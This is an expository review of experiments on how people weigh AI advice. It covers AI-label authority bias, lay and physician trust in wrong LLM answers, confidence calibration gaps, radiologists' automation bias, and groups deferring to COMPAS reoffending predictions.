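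The last column counts only the answers people gave before seeing their partner's, so it shows bias they had picked up in earlier rounds, not copying on the spot. In the group that knew it was working with an AI, the share of "sad" answers reached 61% by the end of the session. The real source affected this bias more than it affected switching, because the program's answers were more biased than people's. The label's effect emerged over time, as bias grew faster in the groups that believed they had an AI partner.

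Two details make the participants' deference seem more reasonable. They read that the AI "was trained to perform the task", which suggests competence as well as identifying the source. The program was also slightly more accurate, with 66% of its answers correct against 63% for the people who had supplied its training data. If the program's errors were independent of a person's, it would be right in about 53% of their disagreements. Switching to its answer could therefore improve accuracy a little while spreading its bias. But participants adopted people's answers labelled as AI almost as often as the program's, even though those answers had no such advantage.

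In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One algorithm overestimated the share by about 25 points, and participants' own estimates rose by about 2 points while they worked with it. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but measurements showed that both had influenced them equally. People can therefore learn an AI's bias without noticing. The experiment did not vary the label, so it doesn't test whether they would have learned less from a person.

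### AI appraisals and journal prestige

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint from Utrecht University, compares the influence of AI with that of a more traditional authority, journal prestige. In its preregistered experiments, 977 people read abstracts, which are short summaries of studies, and decided which studies belonged in a literature review. One group received AI recommendations, another received AI disapprovals, and a third received no AI input. Each participant saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious journal, some with the name of a lesser journal and some with no journal name.

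The AI's appraisals consistently shifted decisions among Western graduate students, Asian graduates and Western professionals. Journal prestige had a limited effect, mainly leading people to include irrelevant abstracts that appeared to come from prestigious journals.

However, the AI recommendation was more relevant to the task than the journal's name. It directly addressed whether to include an abstract, while the name gave almost no information about whether the study was on the right topic, so the name would be expected to matter less. No group received the same appraisals from a human colleague, so the experiments show that AI advice sways people who screen abstracts, but not that a person's advice would sway them less.

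In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a fake news article came from a person and how much came from GPT-2, an early language model. They relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from other students. They also relied more on linguistic experts than on other students, so they may have preferred whichever adviser seemed better qualified. Students could also reasonably expect an AI to be good at recognising machine-written text.

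### Attitudes to AI and wrong suggestions

People differ in how much an AI's suggestion impresses them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report* uses as its main example of automation bias. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared all the suggestions themselves. The evidence needed to check each one was on the same screen.

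A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Scepticism improved accuracy partly because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. If an AI erred in only one case out of 20, a sceptic would have few errors to catch and many chances to reject a correct suggestion, so the same attitude could reduce accuracy.

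Some of the accepted errors may also have had little to do with deference. Participants caught 82% of simple errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Many people might have made the same mistakes without seeing a suggestion. Beck and colleagues did not include a group that worked unaided, which would have shown whether this was the case.

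Half the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and this did not make them more careful afterwards. This seems to conflict with the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, but people in those experiments saw the true result after each forecast, whereas here they had to find the errors themselves. Repeated bad advice may do little to reduce people's trust if nobody points out the errors.

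A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference either. The extra effort of having to type in the correct figure made participants accept more wrong suggestions, but also reject fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who did not have to type anything.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes an experiment in which participants tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones, using guidance labelled as coming from either an AI or people. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart when the guidance had the AI label, but not when it had the human label. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Cabitza (2026) likewise found that trust in automation was a primary factor in how much authority people gave an AI, while their moral attitudes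 affected how far they deferred to it in ethically sensitive situations.

### Where an AI label lowers trust

People often think less of writing when it is labelled as coming from an AI. *Label Over Logic?* found this for comments, and *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a similar bias in how both people and AI systems judge literary style.

Trust in AI-generated news may depend on who publishes it. Yang, Su and Kang (2025), in *The Paradox of Authority and Trust in AI-Generated Content*, found that people trusted AI-generated news less when it came from an authoritative outlet than when it came from another source. They also took longer to decide. Readers may hold respected outlets to a higher standard and object more when those outlets use AI. The study compared types of outlet, so it doesn't show how much people would have trusted the same story with a human byline.

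*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional salesperson, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. The customers may have doubted its advice or simply disliked dealing with a machine.

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions, and prefer doctors who don't consult one. One of the studies they cite, by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, concluded that patients always prefer a human provider to an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed that study's data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and found that patients preferred the human only when both had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred the AI.

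Many of these studies measured trust, liking or purchases, which can change even when people's judgements don't. A reader may give an AI-written argument a low rating and still find it convincing. The policy messages in Hedrih's report were equally persuasive under either label.

### Which tasks and which people

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorted the results by whether people thought AI was more capable than humans at the task, and whether they thought the task required attention to an individual's circumstances. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable and individual attention was unnecessary. In all other cases they favoured humans, by 0.50 standard deviations.

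People tend to prefer AI for tasks they think it does better, but that belief is not always enough. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Lu attributes this resistance to people seeing themselves as unique and doubting that an AI can grasp their situation.

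The need for individual attention may also explain why Logg's participants accepted an algorithm's help with something as subjective as romantic attraction. They were predicting a stranger's ratings, and the result didn't affect their own love lives. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis consistent with this explanation. People showed no significant preference between human and AI sources when they only had to judge the content of advice, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. That preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

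These preferences are also changing. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded to AI less favourably than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the difference was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Only 67 of the results measured behaviour, so the trend mostly concerns what people say about AI. Even so, older evidence of aversion is a poor guide to how people treat AI now.

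An AI label is most likely to make lay people give advice more weight when they are estimating, forecasting or classifying something that has a right answer, have not seen the AI make mistakes, and have little personal stake in the outcome. The effect is probably stronger among people who already like AI, and when the alternative is someone else's opinion. The label tends to reduce trust in creative writing and in advice about a person's own health or feelings. People are less willing to use an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. The professionals in Logg's study gave little weight to advice under either label.

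Many group decisions meet the conditions in which an AI label gives advice more weight. Credit committees and forecasting teams judge other people or distant events, and they often learn the outcome months later, if at all. So they may have few chances to see the AI make mistakes that would lower their trust in it.

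## Why readers and physicians believe wrong answers written by AI

People often read AI-written text without knowing where it came from, so any trust they place in it must come from the text itself. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied this with 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, where registered doctors reply. The researchers generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early LLM. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers used these ratings to class 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy.

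In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions, with one answer to each. The answers were chosen at random from a pool of 90. Doctors had written 30 of them, and the AI had written 30 accurate ones and 30 inaccurate ones. The readers rated each answer as if they were the patient, without knowing who had written it.

| Readers' rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
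|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, and rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. For inaccurate advice, it averaged 3.85 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. This average doesn't show how many readers would have followed the advice, and none of the readers had the illness in question.

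AI authority bias can't explain these ratings, because readers could not tell which answers came from an AI. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed the source of each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, which is close to chance. They rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5, whether they guessed right or wrong.

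Readers said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', although the AI's answers were not longer and scored no better on a standard readability formula. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in a smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to work, and nothing in that sentence would alert a lay reader that it had missed the cause.

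An answer counted as "inaccurate" if most of the four physicians chose "maybe" or worse, so not all of these answers were plainly false. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's as less accurate than the doctors', while six others who did not know it found no significant difference. Lay readers who rated the AI's answers about as highly as doctors' therefore broadly agreed with the physicians who judged blind. But they were poor at telling the AI's better answers from its worse ones, since they called 87% of the "inaccurate" answers valid.

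### Two gaps between an LLM's confidence and its readers' confidence

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible answer, which researchers treat as the model's confidence. This number could help readers judge whether an answer is correct, but they rarely see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared it with readers' own estimates. Across two rounds of experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

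Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration and the model's. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, and the discrimination gap is the difference between the readers' ability to do this and the model's.

Suppose an LLM answers 40 questions and gets 22 right. We can sort all 40 answers by how confident a reader is in them, then sort them again by how confident the model is.

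| Whose confidence | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 90% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 30 points |
| Reader | 60% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 points |
| LLM | 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 0 points |
| LLM | 40% | 20 | 7 (35%) | 5 points |

Calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each row. It is 20 points for the reader and 2.5 for the LLM, so the calibration gap is 17.5 points.

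Discrimination is measured by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one, which gives 22 × 18 = 396 pairs. The score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The reader ranks 120 pairs correctly and ties on 196, which gives (120 + 98) / 396 = 0.55. The LLM ranks 195 correctly and ties on 166, which gives 0.70, so the discrimination gap is 0.15.

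The LLMs scored about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia questions, while readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on both, so the real gaps were similar. Readers of the exam answers were also badly calibrated, mostly because they overestimated how often the LLMs were right.

The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better. But that expectation can't explain why readers were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because people can overrate every answer and still rate the correct ones higher. Similarly, a reader who learns that the LLM is right 55% of the time can lower every estimate, and become better calibrated, without getting any better at spotting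 the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction between following an AI too often and following it in the wrong cases.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the LLM's. Overruling it made them less accurate, since they were right on 33% of those questions and the LLM was right on 39%.

### Length, tone and stated doubt

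In their second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations with three levels of certainty, from "I am sure" to "I am not sure", and three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

Readers' confidence in an answer fell with each step down in its stated certainty, and the effect was strong. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference small enough to be chance. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge.

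In these experiments, the researchers told the LLM when to express doubt, regardless of its actual confidence. To see how wording that reflects the model's confidence could help, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the two happened to match. Both gaps were smaller in those cases. But participants' own answers were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one, though an expert could make more use of the warning.

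Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why LLMs' explanations sound more certain than the underlying probabilities warrant, though they tested neither. Developers train LLMs on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward text that is too convincing. Also, after an LLM writes an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

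In "I'm not sure, but..." (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues also studied how such wording affects reliance and trust. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews this line of work and reports that stated uncertainty can change people's trust, their agreement with an LLM and their performance. But when a long answer has several doubtful passages, readers still have to work out which ones matter for their purpose and what to do about them.

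Some ways of showing uncertainty can make over-reliance on AI worse. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Showing how uncertain the relations within an answer were led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They may have felt that the display made checking unnecessary. If so, they were over-relying on a feature meant to reduce automation bias.

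References can mislead in a similar way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites evidence that a confident tone creates an illusion of competence, and that people tend to trust text with references even when the references are irrelevant or fabricated. Trust usually falls once someone checks the references. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim, although access to sources may help people identify wrong answers.

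### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Physicians know enough to catch many errors that a lay reader would miss. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether they do. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers altered three of the six recommendations to include clinically significant errors that were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

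In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

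The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably greater.

However, the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Some of the difference may have arisen because correct advice helped the comparison group, so the result doesn't show that wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

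The training in the trial may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Physicians may therefore be vulnerable to plausible advice in general, and the AI label may add little.

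Physicians can also underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians would have done far better by copying its answers. This differs from Qazi's trial, where physicians would have done better to reject half of the advice they saw.

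Physicians in both trials needed to tell which advice was sound. Sánchez suggests this is harder for a written diagnosis than for a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has yet tested this explanation.

AI explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, describes an experiment in which clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and to 63.9% when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

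*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a further trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. Physicians who saw accuracy ratings alongside the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Evidently, a warning could still have improved the scores of the physicians without ratings. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the trial doesn't measure how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes such mistakes by itself.

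### How far experience protects radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine a patient's next step in care. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

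| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America, reports that very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, got more than half the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. There were no unaided readings for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those cases they would have misjudged anyway.

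Radiologists at every level of experience also chose the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms on which the AI's suggestion was right. On these figures, an inexperienced radiologist would classify about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers check brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without an AI's marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked something on them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

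Training also seems to help physicians resist wrong risk estimates written by an LLM. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which the more advanced residents were much less susceptible to these estimates, though the sample was too small to measure the difference precisely.

Experience may protect people less when an AI fails to flag something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers the tool missed, the median reader caught 71% without it but only 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that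 eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases.

Surprisingly, the same readers did better with the tool on healthy breasts that it wrongly flagged, giving the all-clear in 39% of cases compared with 21% without it. A false alarm directs radiologists to a particular spot, which experienced ones can dismiss. The tool gives no such prompt when it misses a cancer, so radiologists must search as thoroughly as if they had no tool.

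### Rare errors and the cost of checking

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in practice. Errors affected 30% of the test suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment and half the cases for the physicians who received flawed advice in Qazi's. Sánchez notes that the 30% figure far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. Experiments with so many errors can show that people follow wrong advice, but they overstate how worthwhile checking would be with a more reliable system.

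Suppose a checker spends five minutes on each answer, catches 60% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects 3% of the correct ones. The benefit of checking 100 answers then depends heavily on how many are wrong.

| Result of checking 100 answers | If 50 are wrong | If 2 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 30 | 1.2 |
| Correct answers rejected | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Checking time per wrong answer caught | 17 minutes | about 7 hours |

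If only two answers are wrong, checking every answer takes seven hours per error caught and rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. Checking could still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection, as when a patient having a heart attack goes home because nobody ordered another test.

Checking only the doubtful answers would take less work, but someone has to identify them first. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well LLMs' own confidence signals separate right from wrong answers to factual questions, and finds scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on the discrimination scale. These scores are higher than those of the readers in Steyvers's experiments, but many right and wrong answers still get similar confidence levels. In one example from the paper, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the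 error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of the correct ones.

People could also be worse at catching errors when errors are rare. A doctor who has seen a hundred sound recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one than a participant in an experiment who has just seen two bad ones. People could therefore follow a larger share of wrong advice in practice than in experiments. Beck and colleagues found that early errors did not make people more careful, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, since nobody had pointed those errors out.

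Large trials in ordinary practice avoid artificial error rates. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers discovered between screenings, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI support. Radiologists may still have deferred to some of the AI's mistakes. Sánchez's review includes only one randomised trial that compares physicians given written diagnostic advice from an LLM with unaided physicians. That trial, by Goh, had 50 participants and found no clear benefit.

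## Groups predicting reoffending with an algorithm's advice

The readers and physicians in these experiments worked alone, but juries, medical boards and admissions committees decide together, partly in the hope that one member will catch another's mistake. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, notes that two-person flight crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But those crews had only seconds to respond and little chance to talk.

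In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Of these, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had time to discuss.

The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida, with cases from 2013 and 2014. Participants saw eight facts about each one, including age, race, earlier offences and the current charge. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states have used to score a defendant's risk from 1 to 10. The researchers showed a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

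All participants first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcome of each. COMPAS was right on five of them (62.5%), and participants, who could see its predictions, averaged 63.1%. The practice therefore gave them little reason to think COMPAS was more accurate than they were.

Six more cases followed, without feedback but with a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer. Group members discussed each case in an online chatroom and could move on only when they all chose the same answer. They saw the COMPAS prediction on the screen from the start, without first having to record their own opinion, and an automated message repeated the prediction at the top of the chat.

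| Result on the six cases | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance (followed wrong predictions) | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance (rejected correct predictions) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The small difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could easily be due to chance.

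### Why more reliance barely changed accuracy

COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool the researchers drew the six from, so in 100 such cases it would be right about 57 times and wrong about 43 times. Groups rejected correct predictions 13 percentage points less often than individuals did, which would add about 7.4 correct answers. They also followed wrong predictions 15 points more often, which would remove about 6.5. The net gain for groups would be less than one correct answer per 100 cases.

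The same behaviour could help or harm, depending on how accurate the algorithm is. The next table keeps the reliance rates from the experiment and changes only the algorithm's accuracy.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Individuals' accuracy | Groups' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| 56.7% | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| 80% | 59.8% | 67.2% |

The two effects cancel when the algorithm is right 53.6% of the time, and COMPAS's accuracy happened to be close to that. Real groups would probably not keep the same rates, since they would trust an algorithm less after watching it get most of the practice cases wrong. But the calculation shows why accuracy can stay the same even when the way people use advice changes a lot.

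It's also doubtful that the groups' extra deference was a mistake. In a pilot study, people who judged the same pool of cases without COMPAS were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Always copying COMPAS would have been right 56.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues' framework uses that figure as its rational baseline, and both individuals and groups ended up close to it.

The pilot result also means that the eight facts gave people little evidence they could use against a wrong prediction. So although groups had a higher rate of over-reliance, the experiment is weak evidence of automation bias in the strict sense. It also does not test AI authority bias, because no group received the same predictions from a person.

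### How the advice entered the discussion

Chiang and colleagues found in the chat logs that some groups began with the algorithm's prediction. One member's opening message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and in other groups someone opened by summarising the case and what COMPAS had predicted. The group could then end up debating whether COMPAS was right, and pay less attention to what members would have thought without it.

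In other groups, members reached a view from the defendant's record and cited COMPAS as support. One member argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had been "squeaky clean for 42 years", then added that COMPAS had predicted the same. This can make a case look stronger than it is, because if the speaker had already seen the prediction, it may have influenced their opinion.

COMPAS also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, while another predicted that he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, still unsure, offered to go along with the others. The group needed a unanimous answer to continue, and COMPAS was a convenient way to settle the disagreement, though nobody in this exchange had argued that it was accurate.

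A simple model shows how much a tiebreaker can matter. Suppose two people would each follow a wrong prediction 53% of the time, the rate for individuals in the experiment, and that their judgements are independent. Both would follow it in 28% of cases, both would reject it in 22%, and they would disagree in the other 50%. If they settled disagreements by a coin toss, the pair would still follow the wrong prediction 53% of the time. If they always let the algorithm decide, they would follow it 78% of the time. Under the same rule, a group of three would follow it 90% of the time, because complete agreement is rarer.

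The same rule would give a pair an under-reliance rate of 14%, compared with 37% for individuals, because the pair would reject a correct prediction only if both members did. The groups' actual rates, 68% for over-reliance and 24% for under-reliance, fall between the rates for individuals and for a pair that always uses this rule. So occasional tiebreaking could produce the whole pattern, even if no member trusted COMPAS more than the people working alone did. Majority voting would explain much less of it, because three people who each follow wrong predictions 53% of the time would follow them 54% of the time if they voted.

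Chiang and colleagues give examples of these uses but do not count them, so the number of decisions COMPAS settled this way is unknown. Some groups never mentioned COMPAS, while in others a member kept reminding the rest what it had predicted. The researchers suggest that the other members may have felt pressure to agree with someone who defended it.

Groups could also reject the advice quickly. In one group, a member wrote that a case "could go either way" and that the machine had predicted reoffending. Another objected that this was only a second offence and that the first was committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups tend to accept the algorithm's answer when members have weak, conflicting opinions, and to reject it when one member has a strong objection.

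### Confidence, credit and fairness

The confidence ratings fit that explanation. Individuals were much less confident when they went against COMPAS, but groups were not. Group members who rejected a wrong prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. This difference was only just statistically significant, and confidence did not differ reliably between groups and individuals in the other situations.

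After learning the true outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. For correct decisions, individuals gave COMPAS 0.89 of an equal share of the credit, and group members gave it 0.96 of an equal share, which in a group was a third. Group members did not give COMPAS significantly more blame for wrong decisions than individuals did, so the blame ratings provide no evidence that groups followed it to avoid responsibility.

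COMPAS has a well-known racial bias. In this pool, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 11.1% of the White ones. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but their accuracy differed less by race. Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other measures of fairness, including how often they predicted reoffending for otherwise identical Black and White defendants.

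### Groups whose members thought differently

A few days before the main experiment, participants judged eight cases without COMPAS. Chiang and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge. They called a group diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposing directions. The 13 diverse groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups did so 75% of the time. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate.

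The comparison may partly reflect group size, so it doesn't establish that different viewpoints protect a group from over-reliance. A group counts as diverse under this definition only if every pair of its members differs enough, which is much harder to achieve with three members than with two because there are three pairings instead of one. The 13 diverse groups may therefore have been mostly pairs, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading too much into so few groups.

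The researchers set out to form groups of three, but 43 of the 92 groups shrank to two when someone dropped out or the system removed an inactive member. Another 22 people assigned to groups worked alone because their group never formed. These changes weaken the random assignment, since the people who stayed in a group may have been more patient or attentive than those who left.

The participants were also anonymous lay people who typed short messages to strangers and would never work together again. COMPAS gave them only a yes-or-no prediction, whereas a current LLM could also give reasons for its answer and respond to objections. A parole board with expert members and a week to consider each case might behave quite differently.

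### Four-person groups solving puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found signs of the opposite effect. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles. Of these students, 22 worked alone and the rest worked in face-to-face groups of four. A simulated chatbot gave an answer and an explanation for each puzzle. The researchers had written its answers in advance, making 13 right and 6 wrong. The first nine were all right, so participants had time to start trusting the chatbot before its first mistake.

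Everyone first had a minute to answer each puzzle alone. The individuals then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to make a final choice. The "AI-first" groups saw the chatbot's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The "group-first" groups discussed it for a minute and agreed on a provisional answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to decide.

Individuals got 69.1% of the puzzles right in the end, AI-first groups 78.9% and group-first groups 75.0%. None of the three did significantly better than the chatbot alone, which scored 68.4%.

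Unlike Chiang and colleagues, Natali and colleagues counted a case as automation bias only if the first answer was right, the chatbot was wrong and the final answer was wrong too. By this measure, groups showed less automation bias than individuals, and group-first groups showed less than AI-first groups. Natali and colleagues plot these results without stating the rates, so it's hard to judge how large the differences were.

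The sample was also very small. The paper reports six groups, although its error counts are consistent with seven, and each group received only six wrong answers from the chatbot. One unusually stubborn or able group could have changed the result.

The group-first version makes it possible to separate the benefit of discussion from that of advice. If the groups had combined their members' first answers, giving more weight to confident ones, they would have made 38 errors in 76 answers. They made 32 after discussion, and 19 after seeing the chatbot's advice and discussing for another minute. The groups may have resisted some of the chatbot's mistakes, but they clearly didn't ignore its advice. This final stage removed about twice as many errors as the first discussion did, although Natali and colleagues describe discussion with peers as the most powerful aid to performance.

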